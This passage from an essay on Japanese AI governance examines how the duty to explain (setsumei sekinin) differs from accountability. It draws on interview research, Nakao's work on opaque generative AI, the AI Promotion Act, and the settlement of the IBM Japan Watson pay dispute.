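The applicant has asked for an explanation, so the furniture maker should give one, with the software company's help if necessary. It should have a contact point for such questions and keep the provider's documents available. The ministries do not specify how detailed the explanation must be. "Our system gave you a low score" would be a poor answer because it repeats the result without giving a reason. However, the guidelines do not clearly entitle the applicant to the score or to a list of everything that affected it.

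As the provider, the software company should be able to show how its service processed the application. It should have documented the parts of the service that influence decisions, and it should regularly check the model's results and the grounds for them for bias. If the furniture maker had said in advance that applicants would want reasons, the software company could have passed this on to the developer. The 2019 annex suggests ways to meet such a need, such as choosing a model that people can interpret or using a technique that identifies which features mattered most to a particular result.

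Suppose these checks show that the model took many points off for a two-year gap in employment. If such gaps are more common among women, the model could disadvantage them without using sex as an input. The 2019 annex contains a similar warning about hiring tests. In that case, the developer should be able to produce its records of the training data, the labels and the measures it took against bias, and the provider should ask the developer to reassess the model.

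Besides giving an explanation, the furniture maker should follow its plan for harm to stakeholders, which might mean having someone reread the application and others with similar gaps. The contracts should show whether the developer or the software company has to correct the model, and who pays. Each company's responsible person should make sure this happens. If the applicant sues, the records may help establish who caused the harm, but the court will decide compensation under the law, not principle 7.

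Under the Social Principles alone, the applicant could have expected to learn about the use of AI and its safeguards, and could have argued for being given the reasons as well. But the applicant would not have known which of the three companies had to answer the letter, and none of the companies would have had instructions to keep the records needed for a good answer.

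## Where the two views part and what the evidence shows

The Social Principles and the AI Guidelines for Business also reflect different expectations about whether people behave better when they have to explain themselves, whether anyone can explain an opaque model, and what should happen when an explanation fails.

### Does having to explain improve conduct?

Kutsuma, who treats sanctions as a separate matter, argued from administrative experience that officials prepare decisions more carefully if they may have to explain them. Yoshinobu Nakanishi (中西) interviewed 17 current and former staff of ministries, local governments, national research agencies and national universities for *日本の行政におけるアカウンタビリティの実態* ("The reality of accountability in Japanese public administration"). The interviews took place between November 2019 and July 2021 and lasted about 16 hours in all. Nakanishi asked how accountability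 affected people's work, who had called them to account and over what, and what would have happened if they had failed to satisfy the questioner.

The officials regarded answering questions as an obvious part of their job and said it led to fairer policies backed by better evidence. They drafted answers to likely questions before they knew who would ask, as Kutsuma had predicted. But they also worried that a poor answer would lead to a critical audit finding, a rejected ordinance, a cut in research funds or endless further questioning. Few had ever failed to give a satisfactory account, yet the possibility still influenced them, and Nakanishi concludes that accountability works because of sanctions. The interviews therefore support part of each view. Having to explain seems to change what officials do, but partly because they expect consequences.

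The duty to explain also takes up a great deal of officials' time. One interviewee put much effort into writing sets of model answers, and another had to justify small research projects as fully as large ones. The officials thought some questioners wanted a public performance more than an answer. One official recalled an opposition politician summoning them late at night to defend a staffing budget, apparently to find material to use against the government.

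Questioners asked mostly about procedure and rarely about results. They wanted to know why a policy was necessary, whether it agreed with earlier decisions and whether a contract had followed the rules. An official who sat in on advisory councils said members argued at length about a new scheme but took little interest in it afterwards. Nakanishi says this is partly because the public cares little about results and because results are hard to measure. In welfare, for example, one official thought that neither a fall in the number of recipients nor a rise in their satisfaction would be a proper target. Nakanishi adds that Japanese officials work under an unspoken assumption that government does not make mistakes, so a review that might find one is unwelcome.

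The demand for explanations also pushed officials towards policies that were easy to explain. They used competitive tenders even when they thought they knew the best contractor, because a tender was easier to defend. One official described how rounds of consultation made a proposal less ambitious. Officials kept to policies they had already announced, because changing one would mean explaining both the new policy and why they had abandoned the old one.

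Nakanishi acknowledges that the sample covers a small part of a very varied public sector, and that interviewees' memories may be biased. The study also didn't interview the people who questioned the officials. The officials felt that these questioners had the upper hand, whereas Yamamoto argues that the Japanese government is in the stronger position. The burdens may still be real, but interviews can't establish how many hours officials spent explaining or whether policies got worse.

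Yamamoto compared public high schools in the United States and Japan to find out how the two terms work in practice. As Nakadai summarises the comparison, the American system specifies who is accountable, sets numerical targets in advance, measures performance and attaches rewards and penalties to the results. Japanese schools evaluate themselves and publish their findings to win the understanding and participation of the people whose cooperation they need. The comparison does not settle which system educates pupils better. The Japanese arrangement might improve a school by bringing parents into its work, and numerical targets might lead American schools to neglect whatever is not measured.

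Yamamoto also observes that many American statutes have "accountability" in their titles and that no Japanese statute does. Nakanishi puts more weight on this gap in the law than on the translation. The meaning of "accountability" has grown vague in other countries too, so translating it as *setsumei sekinin* can hardly be the whole cause. If Nakanishi is right, replacing *setsumei sekinin* with the loanword *akauntabiriti* will not help much unless someone also defines the loanword.

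Hirotoku Kojima, a management scholar at Kanagawa University, would get rid of the term. In *経営の自由を縛る「説明責任」の恐ろしさ* ("The terror of the 'duty to explain' that binds the freedom of management"), Kojima (小島, 2010) complains that the duty has no limit, since nobody can say when a manager has explained enough. People usually invoke it after something has gone wrong, and a manager who has done nothing wrong must then prove a negative. Kojima would allow outsiders to pursue a manager only if they would ask the same questions after a good result, and only if an innocent person could easily prove their innocence.

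Kojima wants companies to answer for results instead. A company would publish its goals, including goals other than profit, and state in advance what its managers will do if they miss them. A third party would compare the results with the goals, and managers who fell short would do what they had promised. They would answer only for results they had clearly caused. Kojima bases this proposal on an argument about the structure of company law and offers no data on how companies behave.

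Kojima's proposal suits some uses of AI better than others. A delivery company can count how often its route-planning program makes drivers late, but an employer can't easily count the good applicants its screening program rejected, because it never sees how they would have worked. Deciding whether the model, the data or a hurried recruiter caused a bad result also takes records and someone who can interpret them. Although Kojima offers the proposal as an alternative to explanation, it therefore still depends on a fair amount of explanation, as do the records and named responsible person in principle 7 of the AI Guidelines for Business.

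None of this research tested AI. Nakanishi's officials explained decisions that they or their colleagues had made, for reasons they could mostly recall, and a recruiter explaining a model's score is in a different position. The findings apply more directly to the human decisions around a model, such as whether to buy it and how to check it. The focus on procedure is a plausible risk in those decisions. A company could describe its data and safeguards, as the sixth Social Principle requires, without anyone asking how many people it had treated wrongly. It might also choose a simple model because it is easy to defend, which could reduce accuracy but could also help people find mistakes.

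### Can anyone explain an opaque model?

In *Accountability of Generative AI* (2025), a short workshop paper, Yuri Nakao, a researcher at Fujitsu and the University of Tokyo, argues that nobody can currently fully explain the output of generative AI. Nakao points to the attention mechanism, the part of a language model that adjusts how much weight each word in a text has for the others. Because these weights change with every input, even experts cannot completely trace why a particular output appeared. Outsiders who use a company's model over the internet also can't easily tell whether their own wording or an unannounced change to the model caused its answers to change.

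Nakao distinguishes transparency from accountability. Publishing how a system works does not by itself make anyone answer for it, and can do harm, for instance by exposing marginalised people's efforts to resist those in power. Transparency still helps, because people can more easily take responsibility for a result if they understand how it came about. If researchers learn to make generative AI interpretable, Nakao would hold people to account for it as for any other system, with clear rules about who explains what, and how.

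If that proves impossible, society has to choose between banning the technology, at least for public or high-risk decisions, and using it without fully understanding it. People already use many natural phenomena this way, and Nakao calls such an AI system "artificially created nature". Nakao proposes applying the precautionary principle to these systems, which means guarding against a serious risk before science has established its cause. Under this principle, a chemical plant should stop when nearby residents fall ill, even if nobody has yet proved why, and a new medicine should not reach the public until trials have shown it to be safe.

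Those examples lead to very different rules. If AI were regulated like the chemical plant, a company could use it until signs of harm appeared, but if it were regulated like the medicine, the company would first have to show that it was safe. Nakao does not choose between them and would leave the acceptable level of risk to public discussion through citizens' juries, consensus conferences and online platforms. The Japanese government favours risk rules for each separate use, but Nakao thinks these do not deal with the risks of the technology as a whole.

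*Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) also recommends public participation, but for a different reason. It defines transparency as meaningful if people can act on it, if it is technically possible to produce and if it connects with their lives. Participation can help by letting people contest the design of a system that judges them. For example, parents on a panel might object to how a nursery program treats irregular working hours. They still could not tell one family why the program ranked it fortieth, so participation can supplement an individual explanation but not replace it.

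Opacity is a more serious problem when accountability depends on explanation. Nakao writes that essentially no one can be accountable for an output in the sense of explaining why the technology produced it. But under the definition in the AI Guidelines for Business, a company can be accountable for a model it does not fully understand, since it can still correct a decision, switch the system off or pay damages. Ohya made a similar point to the other drafters of the Social Principles.

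Whether a company needs a complete trace of a model's calculations depends on what people want explained. Applicants usually want to know which facts counted against them and whether a person considered their case, and a company can often find that out without a complete trace. If it suspects that a gap in employment lowered a score, it can submit the same application without the gap and compare the scores. A language model can also give reasons for its answer, but those reasons are more output from the model, not a record of how it reached that answer. They may be convincing but wrong, so a company should test them in the same way before sending them to anyone.

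The Japanese government accepts that explanations of AI are often inadequate. In *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization* (2025), the Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters, a body of all the cabinet ministers led by the prime minister, names insufficient explainability as one reason for revising safeguards quickly. It asks businesses for explainability "within reasonable limits", which includes displaying the sources, such as websites, on which an output relies and responding as far as possible to requests for training data. If technical limits or trade secrets prevent a business from meeting a request, the headquarters expects it at least to consider the request sincerely and discuss it.

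### What follows when nobody explains

The AI Guidelines for Business are not binding, though the two ministries warn that a company whose efforts society finds inadequate may lose business. In May 2025 the Diet also passed a statute on AI, usually called the AI Promotion Act, which took full effect on 1 September that year.

The Act contains 28 articles and no penalties. One Asia Lawyers Group (2026), in its newsletter for companies *日本の AI 法制* ("Japan's AI legislation"), says that only Article 7 is in substance addressed to business. Under that article, companies that use AI must try to use it actively to make their work more efficient and create new industries, and they must cooperate with government measures. The duty to cooperate is worded more strongly, but neither duty requires a company to explain a decision to the person it affects. Tanaka, Wachi and colleagues (2025), in *Japan*,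 a guide to AI law by the firm Mori Hamada & Matsumoto, also find no specific obligations in the Act.

The government can apply some pressure. Under Article 16, it is to study cases in which improper use of AI has infringed people's rights, and to give businesses guidance and advice based on what it learns. One Asia Lawyers Group cites press reports that the government may also name a company. A Diet committee asked the government not to demand excessive disclosure from companies when it uses these powers.

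An early case concerned Grok, Elon Musk's AI service, which people had used to make fake sexual images of real people. Japan's Cabinet Office asked Grok's provider, X Corp, for immediate improvements. *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the company had not replied by 16 January 2026. The minister responsible, Kimi Onoda, promised to examine all options, including legal ones. One possibility was guidance under the new Act, according to Bernama, the Malaysian news agency. The government asked for safer software rather than an explanation of a decision, but the case shows how it can begin to deal with a company that doesn't answer.

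#### The word in the government's guidance

The Strategic Headquarters' guideline of December 2025 implements Article 13 of the Act, which requires the government to prepare guidance in line with international norms. The guideline is not binding either. The Japanese text, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の適正性確保に関する指針* by the 人工知能戦略本部 (2025), uses *akauntabiriti* throughout and never *setsumei sekinin*. A footnote defines the word as taking responsibility for one's own actions and decisions, and acting to fulfil it. Individuals and organisations should do this within reasonable limits, by making clear who is responsible and setting up ways to carry out that responsibility. The guideline places disclosure under transparency, as the AI Guidelines for Business do.

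The headquarters bases the guideline on the ideals of the Social Principles, and so keeps their authority while dropping their main word for accountability. But the older meaning remains in the chapter on government, the only one with a separate heading for accountability. Public bodies that use AI are to keep the grounds for their decisions as clear as possible to fulfil their *akauntabiriti* to the people. This is close to the duty to explain in the information disclosure law. The loanword now has both meanings, and readers have to tell from context which one applies.

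The government may change the rules. In its second national AI plan, which the cabinet approved in July 2026, it promises to constantly review the system, including the Act, and to further study who should be responsible when AI causes harm. In April 2026 the industry ministry issued guidance on how existing civil law applies to AI. The guidance distinguishes AI that assists a person from AI that a person relies on or that replaces them.

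#### Who has to prove what

For now, someone harmed by AI must rely mainly on general law. Tanaka and colleagues explain that a person claiming damages for negligence under the Civil Code must prove that the other side failed to prevent a harm it could have foreseen. That is likely to be very difficult if nobody can readily explain how the system was developed or reached its decision. The Product Liability Act requires proof of a defect instead, but it covers software only as part of a physical product. Neither statute presumes a defect or a causal link, though courts have sometimes eased the burden for people who could not obtain enough information about a product.

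Kojima worries that the duty to explain makes managers prove their innocence. In court, however, the injured person usually has to prove their case, and a poor explanation leaves them without evidence. A company can accept in principle that it must pay for harm it causes and still pay nothing if nobody can show that it caused any. Bearing legal responsibility therefore depends more on explanation than the definition in the AI Guidelines for Business suggests.

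#### The pay dispute at IBM Japan

A dispute at IBM Japan shows what employees can obtain when another law requires a company to answer. In August 2019 the company announced that it would use its AI system Watson in setting pay. Its union, JMITU, demanded in collective bargaining to know what the system took into account and what it proposed to managers. IBM Japan refused. In April 2020 the union complained to the Tokyo labour relations commission that the refusal violated the Labour Union Act, which forbids bargaining in bad faith and interfering with unions.

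The two sides settled on 1 August 2024, more than four years later. The union's statement, *AI不当労働行為事件勝利和解* (JMITU, 2024), lists what IBM Japan agreed to do:

- disclose to the union the headings of all the items the AI considers in assessing pay;
- explain how those items relate to the evaluation criteria in the company's pay rules;
- disclose the AI's proposals, as far as necessary, when the union raises a specific doubt about a member's pay, such as a cut or a low rating;
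- discuss any later doubts about the AI's method of assessment in good faith.

The promise of "all the factors" in the union's English version sounds broader than the headings in the Japanese. The settlement terms do not mention the algorithm or the weight of each item, and the union listed the fairness of the AI's criteria and algorithm as a future task. The published terms also include no promise to correct anyone's salary. Because the parties settled, the commission did not decide whether the refusal was unlawful, so the case sets no precedent for other employers.

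Even so, the union gained more than a general description of the system. It can compare the items with the pay rules, ask about a particular member and see what the AI proposed to that person's manager. None of this requires anyone to trace the model's calculations. In Japanese, the union says it imposed *ōtō sekinin* (応答責任), a responsibility to respond, on the company. In English, it describes this as holding the company "accountable". The Japanese term fits because the settlement obliges the company to keep answering questions as they arise.

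The union could insist on answers because labour law required IBM Japan to bargain with it, and because it could complain to a commission. A rejected job applicant usually has neither a union nor a continuing relationship with the employer, and the AI Promotion Act does not provide a substitute.
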